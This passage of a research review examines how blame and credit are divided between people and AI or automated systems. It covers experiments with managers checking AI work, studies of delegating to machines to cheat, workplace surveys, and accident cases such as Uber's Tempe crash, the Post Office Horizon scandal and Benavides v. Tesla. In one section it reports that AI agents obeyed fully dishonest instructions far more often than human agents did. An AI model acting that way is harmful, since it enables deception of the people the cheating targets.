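Because managers divided the accountability after reviewing the documents, their answers may also have been self-serving. Some may have known they had done a poor job and then decided that the documents were not really their responsibility. In that case, poor checking would have caused the shift in accountability. Researchers could test this by asking some managers about accountability before the review and others after it.

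The subgroup results don't support another possible explanation, that managers trusted the AI employee more. HCAMag mentions that managers may assume their organization would not have given them a bad one. But managers in the subgroup were no more confident about signing off on an AI employee's drafts than on a tool's, and they asked for more reviews, which people have less reason to do when they trust a draft.

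Managers can also neglect checking without shifting blame to anyone. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model in which workers weigh the effort of checking against its benefit to them. In the model, very small differences in how well workers can verify an AI's work can lead them to behave very differently, and some rationally delegate more than their employer would want. This could explain why some people check much more than others in the same office. It explains the experiment less well, because the researchers assigned the accounts at random and the documents were equally hard to check in every group.

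### Were the managers passing the buck?

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, interprets the extra requests for review as "passing the buck". In an interview for *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), he adds that this creates more work for somebody else. The later version of the paper calls it a "hot potato" effect. According to Heil, this version argues that asking for another review leaves a record that the manager did not sign off alone, which may reduce the blame for any errors. This motive is realistic, since mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists who had looked at a scan twice.

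But the experiment's rules rewarded managers for recognizing that they had done badly. Asking for a review made sense for anyone who thought they had probably missed more than half of the errors. In the subgroup, managers with an AI employee missed about 70% on average, so asking was probably the right decision for most of them. It would also have been right for many managers who did not ask. The requests may therefore show that managers doubted their own work. They did not require any colleague to do anything.

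Extra reviews might even make up for weaker checking. With an AI tool, managers in the subgroup caught 37% of errors and half of them requested another review. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of whatever remains, and that managers who request a review have missed as many errors as those who don't. The total share caught is then:

- AI tool: 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.37 = 49%
- AI employee: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × 0.37 = 49%

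The final documents would be equally accurate, but the organization would pay for 22 more reviews per 100 managers. If the second reviewer also checked an AI employee's work less carefully and caught only 30% of the remaining errors, the second total would fall to 45%. Wiles and colleagues did not observe any later reviews, so they can't tell which case is more realistic.

### What the public summaries left out

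Three of the four researchers work at the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG's summaries present the subgroup result as if it applied to everyone. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* and *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) both cite a study of more than 1,200 managers and report that they caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an AI employee. Neither summary mentions organization charts. O’Donnell (2026) repeats the figure without the qualification in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*.

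The March draft rules out a fall of that size across all managers. On average, managers with an AI tool caught 41% of the errors, so an 18% fall would be about 7 percentage points. The estimated fall for the full sample is 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval for the change from about −4 to +4. For the subgroup, 18% is a fair description, since accuracy fell by 16% and the share of errors caught fell by about 19%. The abstract on Wiles's research page, *WORKS IN PROGRESS*, gives the 16% figure and specifies that it applies to organizations that already list AI agents. Krass, HCAMag and The Star also specify this.

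The omission matters because 77% of the managers surveyed did not report having AI agents on their organization charts. For those managers' employers, the experiment is not good evidence that describing an AI as an employee makes managers less careful.

Some summaries also mix the survey with the experiment. On the institute's website, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues list damage to professional identity and trust among the findings of a randomized experiment. Rogelberg writes that participants who had an AI employee were more worried about losing their jobs and trusted their organization's use of AI less. In the March draft, these links come from the survey, where managers whose leaders presented AI as an employee were more worried and less trusting. Their organizations may differ from the others in many other ways. When the researchers randomly assigned which managers received the account of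 an AI employee, they found no effect on worries about job security.

### Delegating to avoid guilt or punishment

The managers in Wiles and colleagues' study did not choose who drafted the documents. Economists have studied whether people deliberately use machines to benefit from a harmful or dishonest act without feeling guilty or facing punishment. Three experiments measured different parts of this behavior.

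In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2019), Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel measured what people chose and how responsible and guilty they felt. They used a version of the dictator game, in which people decide how much money to keep and how much to give to someone who has no say. The decision was made jointly by either two people or a person and a computer. People felt no less responsible or guilty when they shared the decision with a computer than with another person, and their choices hardly differed.

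*Hiding Behind Machines*, a 2022 paper by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, describes a laboratory experiment in which people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment by others more easily than people who delegated it to a person. Someone could therefore gain from delegating to a machine even if it didn't make them feel less guilty. Observers are not always so lenient, though, since mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had missed something that an AI found.

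In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher die rolls, which gave them a reason to lie. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That fell to 12–16% when a machine reported for them and they could only set its general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. People were much more honest when they instead had to give the machine explicit rules for what to report. This suggests that a vague goal makes cheating easier because people don't have to tell the machine explicitly to lie.

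Köbis and colleagues also compared human and AI agents that received written instructions. People did not consistently ask the AI to cheat more often than they asked a human, but the AI was far more likely than a human to obey fully dishonest instructions. A human assistant can stop a dishonest plan by refusing, and delegating to a machine often removes that obstacle. The experiment did not measure whether people felt less responsible or expected less blame, so it can't show that either motivated them. People cheated more when they delegated by setting vague goals, whether delegation was optional or required, so employees required to use an AI agent may face the same temptation.

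## Surveys and interviews at work

How carefully employees check an AI system's work may depend on who they expect to take the blame for its mistakes. Surveys and interviews let researchers ask employees about credit and blame in their real jobs, but most respondents answer without a particular success or failure in mind.

### Computer science students in 1995

Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, asked whether people who "blame the computer" really mean it. They interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates at a research university in California for an hour and a half each. The students considered two computer errors, one in which a system gave a cancer patient too much radiation and one in which a system rejected a qualified job applicant. The researchers also varied the human role: no person was involved, someone with little authority or expertise (such as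 a hospital orderly) operated the system, or an expert (such as the attending physician) oversaw it.

Seventy-nine percent of the students said computers can make decisions, 45% said computers can have intentions, and 83% said computers can do at least one of the two. On average, 21% of the students consistently blamed the computer itself for the error. That is about six people, so the share among similar students could plausibly be from 10% to 38%.

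Friedman and Millett conclude that these students held the computer morally responsible, but the students' reasons suggest that they held the computer causally responsible and people morally responsible. When students blamed the computer, 96% of their reasons were that it had played a part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, 80% of their reasons were that the person had failed to meet a reasonable standard, for instance through negligence. If a survey's only question is who is to blame, its results will not distinguish between these two kinds of responsibility.

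When the students excused people, in 41% of cases it was because the person had deferred to an authority, perhaps out of habit or because they had little autonomy. An employee who follows an AI system's recommendation today might hope to be excused for the same reason.

### Who answers for an AI's mistakes

The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school and the market research firm GBK Collective surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees at large US companies for *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (October 2026). It was their fourth annual survey and the first to compare leaders' views with those of entry- and mid-level employees, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026).

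*Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Wharton's study found a split over who is to blame, and that managers find it unclear who should be held responsible as companies give AI systems more autonomy. Managers could give different answers in a national survey even if they all knew their own company's rule, because one company may hold the user responsible and another its IT department. Researchers could find out whether managers are confused or are following different rules by asking several people at the same company.

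Some companies probably lack a rule for who answers for the AI mistakes that slip through. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit*, writes that organizations have not settled this, and Sonny Tambe, one of the survey's leaders, gave it as an example of the work ahead of them. The question affects a lot of people, because 72% of managers and more senior leaders, and 82% of vice presidents and above, said their focus had shifted from producing work to managing what AI produces. Although 67% of respondents said they use AI agents, only 17% let them act autonomously, so a person could often have caught the mistake.

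Leaders and employees may also honestly disagree about whether an employee who misses an AI's error deserves blame. In Wharton and GBK Collective's survey, 78% of leaders believed that employees get adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry- and mid-level employees agreed. A manager who thinks the employee was well trained will probably see carelessness, while the employee may feel that nobody had explained what to look for.

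Asana, which sells workplace software, asked workers about responsibility more directly. Startups Magazine's *UK companies lack accountability on AI errors* describes its survey of 2,025 workers, about half of them in the UK. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* dates the survey to 2025 and mentions that the other workers were in the US. They gave these answers about who is responsible when an AI agent fails:

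| Answer | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| No one, or don't know | 39% |
| The end user | 20% |
| The IT team | 18% |
| The agent's creator | 9% |

(If workers could choose only one answer, the remaining 14% must have said something else.)

The 39% combines workers who said that no one is responsible with workers who didn't know who is. Those in the first group may mean that mistakes have no consequences at their company, or that nobody deserves blame for unpredictable software. Those in the second may work for a company that has a clear rule but hasn't told them about it. ITPro reports that a third of the workers did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI, which suggests that many of the 39% belong to the second group.

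Asana surveyed workers in two countries, and Wharton surveyed American managers a year later. Both surveys point to unclear expectations. Asana sells workplace software, so it has a commercial interest in its findings. It recommends that companies treat AI agents like teammates and give them context about the team's work, which is the kind of information its software holds. Wiles and colleagues' results for organizations that include AI agents on their organization charts give companies some reason to be careful with this advice.

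Only 18% of organizations measure the errors their AI agents make, according to Startups Magazine. Without such records, users who overrate their own reliability and underrate the AI's may never find out.

### What senior executives say

Company leaders, too, are often unsure who is responsible for decisions about AI. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer in which only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear which executive or team makes these decisions. Among board members, who are further from the daily work, 53% said so. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) covers a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group, in which 37% said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear.

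These two surveys asked who makes decisions, which is different from who takes the blame. A company may let each department choose its own AI tools and still hold the chief information officer accountable when one of those tools leaks customer data. *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don’t fully control* (2026) suggests that this is common. It describes an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, in which two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Seventy percent of respondents said their business was deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it.

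The executives may well be right, but they were describing their own position, and saying they are accountable for something they can't control also gives them an excuse if it goes wrong. The head of a sales department, for example, might say that IT approved the tool. Executives also routinely answer for things they don't fully control, such as the work of their staff, so the complaint is serious only if they lack the power to restrict or switch off the systems. IBM sells AI software and consulting, so it gains if executives worry about this.

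### Hiding AI use and blaming AI

Some employees admit to taking credit for what AI produced. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57 percent of the employees surveyed said they hid their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own. This could mean anything from submitting a chatbot's report unread to letting it reword an email, so the figure does not measure how many people claimed credit they had not earned.

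Glean's *Work AI Index* (2026) reports that 28% of workers admit to blaming AI for their own mistakes. The index draws on a survey of 6,000 full-time digital workers in the US, the UK and Australia, and Glean sells an AI platform for workplaces. It gives the example of Michael, who never opened the source file and blamed the tool when a discrepancy came up in a discussion. His explanation may be partly true if the tool also made an error.

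The 28% is probably a poor measure of self-serving bias, because people can admit to blaming AI for their own mistake only if they know the mistake was theirs. Someone whose bias has convinced them that the AI was at fault would truthfully answer no. The figure therefore includes only people who knowingly shifted blame or have since changed their minds.

Surveys that ask only about failures have the same limitation as the loan experiments, as a made-up example shows. Two companies each ask 100 employees about their latest success and their latest failure with AI:

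| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who mainly credit the AI for the success | 60 | 20 |
| Employees who mainly blame the AI for the failure | 60 | 60 |

Employees at a hypothetical company A see the AI as the main cause of successes and failures alike. At company B, employees blame it for failures three times as often as they credit it for successes, which is a self-serving pattern. A survey that asked only about failures, like Asana's, would get the same result at both companies, however many people it included. To reveal the pattern, a survey has to ask the same people, or at least comparable groups, about both successes and failures. Even then, company B's employees might be judging the AI's role accurately.

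An employee who has presented a chatbot's analysis as their own can't blame the chatbot for an error without revealing that they used it. The most self-serving approach would be to mention the AI only when the work fails. The two surveys can't show how many people do this because they asked different people, and since 57% and 28% add up to less than 100%, there may be no overlap. A better survey would ask each employee about one success and one failure, what the AI did in each, and whom they told about it. Wei and colleagues used a similar paired design in their survey on ownership.

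### Workers who explain decisions that an AI made

Interviews can show why a worker feels unfairly blamed, which a percentage can't. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the US for about an hour and a half each at their workplaces. All had used an AI system in their job for at least three months. Their positions differed a good deal:

| | Healthcare (6 people) | Finance (5 people) | Management (5 people) |
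|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses | Approved or denied loans | Scheduled shifts, allocated resources or made recommendations |
| Who decided | The clinician | The AI | The AI's output was the default |
| What the worker had to justify | Their own decision | The AI's decision | Any departure from the AI's output |

Only the finance workers regularly had to explain decisions that an AI had made. As one banker said of rejected customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. The officer could not explain why and could only apologize. Two branch managers recalled customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the system had missed this context, but they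 had few ways to add it or change the result.

Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide has passed to an AI. But the bankers described having to explain decisions, and customers who demand an explanation don't necessarily think the banker did wrong. The interviews also focused on difficulties, so they can't show whether bankers who say "the system decided" after a denial take credit when the system approves a loan.

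The management workers faced a different kind of pressure. A recruiting director said that the team usually followed the AI's recommendation and that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". This can lead people to follow advice they believe is wrong. Suppose the director thinks there is a 70% chance that their own candidate is better than the AI's. If the director follows the AI and turns out to be wrong, colleagues will assign 20 points of blame, but they will assign 100 for a wrong decision to overrule it. The expected blame is then:

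- 0.7 × 20 = 14 points for following the AI;
- 0.3 × 100 = 30 points for overruling it.

A director who wants to avoid blame will follow the AI, even though their own candidate is more than twice as likely to be the better one. With these invented numbers, overruling the AI is safer only if the director is more than 100 / 120 = 83% sure of their own candidate. Mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing a bleed when the AI had found it, which suggests that such fears can be realistic.

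With 16 people, the study can identify problems but can't show how common they are. Nearly everyone in each field had the same relationship to their AI system, so the bankers' frustrations may have as much to do with lending as with AI. Lee and colleagues did not interview the executives who introduced the systems or the customers who received the decisions. The interviews are also older than the publication date suggests, because the researchers published results from the second part of the same sessions in 2024. The systems were specialized for tasks such as reading scans and underwriting loans, and the study's definition of AI included software that follows fixed rules. Workers may have more influence over a chatbot they can question, or less over an agent that acts before they have read its plan.

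A longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology found that employees had a similar duty to defend an AI's decisions. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) summarizes this work, which Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić described in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026. Having to give explanations often pushed employees to go along with the AI if they had no way to keep learning from the people who heard them. Employees under that pressure are less likely to report that the AI may be wrong.

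SmarterArticles also reports on a panel of 29 AI experts convened by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG in September 2026. Seventy-two percent agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers, and the accompanying article recommended naming an accountable human for every decision. This would help the workers in Asana's survey who did not know who was responsible. But the bankers' customers already knew whom to ask, and it did them little good because the bankers could neither explain nor change the decision. Naming someone only settles in advance who will be blamed, unless that person has the information and authority to correct the system.

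## Accident case studies and the moral crumple zone

The bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed had to answer to customers for an AI's decisions. When an automated system causes a death or a large financial loss, the person closest to the system may have to answer for it in court. Case studies of such failures draw on official investigations, which often establish in detail what the machine did and what its operator could have known.

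### Elish's argument

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the concept after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, an operator who had little control over it takes the blame, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, a summary of an early talk, gives the argument in roughly these steps:

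1. Automation spreads control over an operation among many people, including designers, managers and operators.
2. The law and public intuition still look for one person to hold responsible.
3. The blame therefore lands on the nearest operator, whether or not anyone intended this.

Elish focuses mainly on how the press and the public assign blame, particularly in the US, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. Elish also expects public perceptions to influence courts and official reports. MIT Technology Review points out that who deserves the blame and who gets it are separate questions. An operator is a moral crumple zone only if the two answers differ, so whether the term fits a case depends on what the operator could have known and done.

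### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Workers clearing a clogged pipe had accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor. The automatic systems shut the reactor down and started backup pumps, as designed. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain out, and the backup water couldn't get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier.

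The control room had no indicator for the closed valves and no direct reading of the water level in the core. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it "primarily on human error". A presidential commission recommended more attention to control room design, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the operators deserved most of the blame, because the accident would probably also have been minor if the relief valve had closed or the operators had had a reliable water gauge. Elish adds that managers had known about the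 clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on the way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus's computers normally overrode any command that would make the aircraft stall, meaning that its wings would lose lift. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot and the stall protection both switched off. One of the junior pilots then pulled the nose up. The correct response to a stall is to lower the nose, and the aircraft was high enough for the crew to recover.

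A synthetic voice warned of the stall, but the design made the warning misleading. Once the nose was far too high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to cause the stall. The control sticks also didn't show either pilot what the other was doing, and at one point one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back.

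French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of the frozen sensors, the crew's responses and training, and feedback from the aircraft's systems. American news reports focused on the crew. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish also points to a certification rule that would have directed blame at the pilots no matter how fairly journalists covered the crash. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The Air France autopilot met that standard, so under the rule only the crew could have failed. But much of the problem was in how the pilots and software worked together, which certification does not cover.

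Operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s, a computerized radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to detect the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame just after a well-publicized accident, particularly if they seemed able to intervene and the technology worked as designed.

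### Praising autopilots and blaming pilots

Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, looked for the same pattern in the history of aviation. In 1947, an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control. *Time* magazine called its equipment "the Brain" and reported that the crew, with little to do, played cards and read books. Engineers and journalists increasingly credited automation for safe flights, but pilots remained responsible for accidents.

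Courts sometimes faulted pilots for not using the autopilot. In one case, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet, and the court blamed the pilot because the autopilot would have corrected for it. In another case, an airliner had flown into a mountain, and the victims' side argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because its switch had no guard. The manufacturer won because its manual warned that the autopilot could be switched off by accident. Elish and Hwang also describe a case that an aircraft manufacturer lost, in which there was good evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned, but such evidence rarely survives a crash.

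Federal rules require an autopilot's design to leave the pilot three seconds to correct a malfunction during climb, cruise or descent, and one second during takeoff or landing. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these times. Another rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, whatever the autopilot does.

However, pilots often did not pay damages for these accidents. The defendants in the early lawsuits were typically airlines, and in one case an appeals court required the airline to prove that it could not have prevented an autopilot malfunction. Autopilot manufacturers avoided liability most reliably. A finding of pilot error can therefore protect the manufacturer and leave the airline liable, and it damages the pilot's reputation whichever company pays.

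### The Uber test car in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

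The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 45 mph, a car travels about 113 metres in that time, and a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 70 metres to stop. But the software was designed to rely on the operator instead of emergency braking when it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking system. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone, looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

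The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system closely because it usually works. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the operators in each car to one less than five months before the crash, and the unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

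The operator fits the definition of a moral crumple zone only in part, because watching the road could have prevented the crash, which gave the operator real control over it. Elish, writing before the final report, thought the operator might have been looking at the screen used to monitor the car, but the NTSB's evidence about the phone weakens that defence. The NTSB also called the long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", however, and Uber had given one person a job that people predictably do badly, while removing both the second person and the backup brakes.

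The criminal consequences were much more one-sided than the NTSB's findings. Days after the crash, the Tempe police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the operator. In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

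The NTSB does not assign blame, because its job is to prevent future accidents. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but all six of its new recommendations went to organizations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to the state of Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Horizon is accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, the state-owned company that oversees Britain's post office branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run many of the branches, used it to record their takings. Errors in Horizon made it look as if money was missing. The *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) acknowledges that the system's failures led to wrongful suspensions, terminations and prosecutions over more than two decades. The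 inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes how some people were held responsible for small sums and others went to prison. *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*, by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, puts the number of subpostmasters seeking justice at over 700.

Trust in the software could turn an accounting error into an accusation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year 20 subpostmasters steal from their branches and software errors create false shortfalls at 80 others. An investigator who assumes the software is always right will suspect all 100 people, 80 of whom are innocent. Each of the 80 sees only one unexplained shortfall and may suspect their own bookkeeping. The company can see all 100 cases, so it has a much better chance of noticing that the software is faulty.

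*Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that the inquiry's chairman, the former judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that Post Office bosses "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" while prosecuting subpostmasters. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* quotes the finding that senior and more junior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Employees who knew this and still vouched for the data were being dishonest, but those who merely should have known may have sincerely trusted the system, perhaps because doubting it would have been awkward.

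Subpostmasters who had done nothing wrong fit the definition of a moral crumple zone better than the Uber operator does. But Horizon does not match the conditions Elish drew from the Therac-25. People blamed the users even though there was no sudden, famous accident and the software had malfunctioned. One difference may be the evidence. Patients' injuries were proof of an overdose whatever the Therac-25 displayed, whereas Horizon's own figures were often the main proof that any money was missing.

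Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions with a special law in 2024. Williams published the first volume of the final report, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025, and the government responded that October. The rest of the report was still unpublished in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, September 2026 was the earliest it could appear, and even that looked unlikely. The police were waiting for the full report before recommending any charges over possible crimes at the Post Office.

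### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing next to. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

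The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out evidence against both McGee and Tesla:

| Evidence against the driver | Evidence against Tesla |
|---|---|
| McGee pressed the accelerator and overrode a 45 mph limit. | The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. |
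| About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake. | The manual said to use Autopilot's steering only on highways, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. |
| McGee would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. | Tesla recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months but did not significantly restrict McGee's use of Autopilot. |
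| McGee knew that the driver had to watch for stop signs. | McGee expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. |

In the minutes after the crash, McGee told the emergency operator about dropping the phone and looking down, and did not blame the car. McGee later testified to believing that Autopilot and the emergency braking had malfunctioned. The change may have been self-serving, but McGee may also have learned in the meantime that the car had detected the SUV.

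In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. McGee had already settled with the victims' side and was not a defendant. Tesla's third of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The jury thus held the driver mostly responsible but still thought the company deserved severe punishment.

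Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it and that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. It warned that manufacturers will stop adding such features if they have to pay for the crashes those drivers cause. The argument has some force, because a system can reduce crashes overall and still contribute to a particular one. But it doesn't explain why Tesla did so little about a driver whose inattention it had recorded 23 times.

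Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had rejected the claim that McGee was solely responsible. She reasoned that his careless driving did not decide the question, "particularly given McGee's testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision" (Stempel, 2025). In February 2026 she upheld the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

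Tesla has appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July 2026 asking the appeals court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also filed a brief against the verdict, and its page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

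Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' side did not exist. Tesla had earlier denied any cover-up. A driver can describe dropping a phone, but there is no way to show that the car detected the SUV without the data. If the manufacturer controls that data, people may hear much more about the driver's mistake than about the machine's.

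### Objections to the concept

Elish chose accidents in which operators took the blame, so these cases can't show how often that happens. More broadly, Elish and Hwang report that the NTSB attributed most accidents involving US airlines between 1978 and 1990 to pilots or crew. But that doesn't prove the blame was unfair, because more reliable machines increase the human share of the accidents that remain. Suppose mechanical failures cause 60 accidents a year and pilots' mistakes cause 40. If better technology cuts these to 10 and 30, pilots will cause 75% of accidents instead of 40%, even though they cause fewer accidents.

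Elish can partly answer the charge of picking cases to fit the idea. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) first appeared online nearly two years before the Tempe crash, so the crash tests an existing idea. The criminal case went largely as that idea would predict. Awad and Levine's experiments are better evidence that the tendency is general, since participants blamed a human driver more than a machine when both had made mistakes.

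Elish accepts that operators make real mistakes, and writes that the actions of the staff at Three Mile Island undoubtedly contributed to the accident. But Elish argues that they received more blame than their control over events warranted. This is hard to test because there is no agreed way to calculate the right share of blame, which also makes it easy to apply the term "moral crumple zone" too widely. For example, Elish suggests that human drivers who ran into the back of Google's self-driving cars may have been moral crumple zones, since the cars perhaps drove more cautiously than people expected. That is possible, but the paper has no evidence about who caused those collisions.

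In 1974, the aviation safety expert Jerome Lederer suggested that investigators replace "pilot error" with more specific categories, such as error induced by the aircraft's design or caused by the environment. An investigator who recorded a pilot's mistake would then also have to say what led to it.

Another objection is that manufacturers sometimes do have to pay, as Tesla and the maker of the Therac-25 did. Elish never claimed that every automated system has a moral crumple zone, but the concept is of limited use if it can't be used to predict which ones do. The outcome may depend on the victim's position. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla won an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver bringing the case had been drinking, whereas Benavides was a bystander.

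Access to evidence may matter even more. The Therac-25's manufacturer took the blame after a long technical inquiry, and the aircraft manufacturer that lost in court faced unusually good evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. In the Horizon cases, courts convicted people based on the software's output. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that operators are most at risk of being blamed when no independent party can check what the machine did.

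### How this differs from self-serving bias

A self-serving judge protects their own reputation. But when an operator becomes a moral crumple zone, the blame often protects the reputation of an organization, such as the autopilot's manufacturer, and the people assigning the blame may gain nothing.

The operator can end up with most of the blame even if no one involved is biased. A reporter on deadline may rely on a press release from the company that runs the plant. An inspector may apply a certification standard that covers the autopilot but not how pilots use it, and a judge may apply a rule that makes the pilot responsible. Some of the people involved may also be biased. The managers who wrote the press release had reputations to protect, and so did the Post Office executives who insisted that Horizon was accurate.

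The two explanations also differ on who gets credit. People with a self-serving bias who work with a machine take the credit for success and blame the machine for failure. In Elish and Hwang's history, the machine gets the credit and the human gets the blame.

Self-serving bias and narrow investigations need different remedies. Having an outsider assign blame should reduce self-serving bias, as Coutts and colleagues' control group suggests. But an outsider who uses the same narrow standard and the same company-supplied data will probably blame the operator too. To protect operators, an organization has to widen what investigators examine and give them independent access to the machine's records.

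### When an AI takes the blame for a person

Blame can also move from a person to an AI. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*, compared successful and unsuccessful conversations in a standard messaging app and in one where an AI suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the person they were talking to. They seemed to think the AI had influenced the conversation only when something went wrong.

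The participants were excusing someone else, so this is not self-serving bias in the usual sense. The result also differs from Longin and colleagues' finding that a car assistant got far more credit when a crash was avoided than blame when one happened. People may expect a conversation to go well and look for a cause only when it doesn't, whereas an avoided crash is remarkable enough to need explaining.

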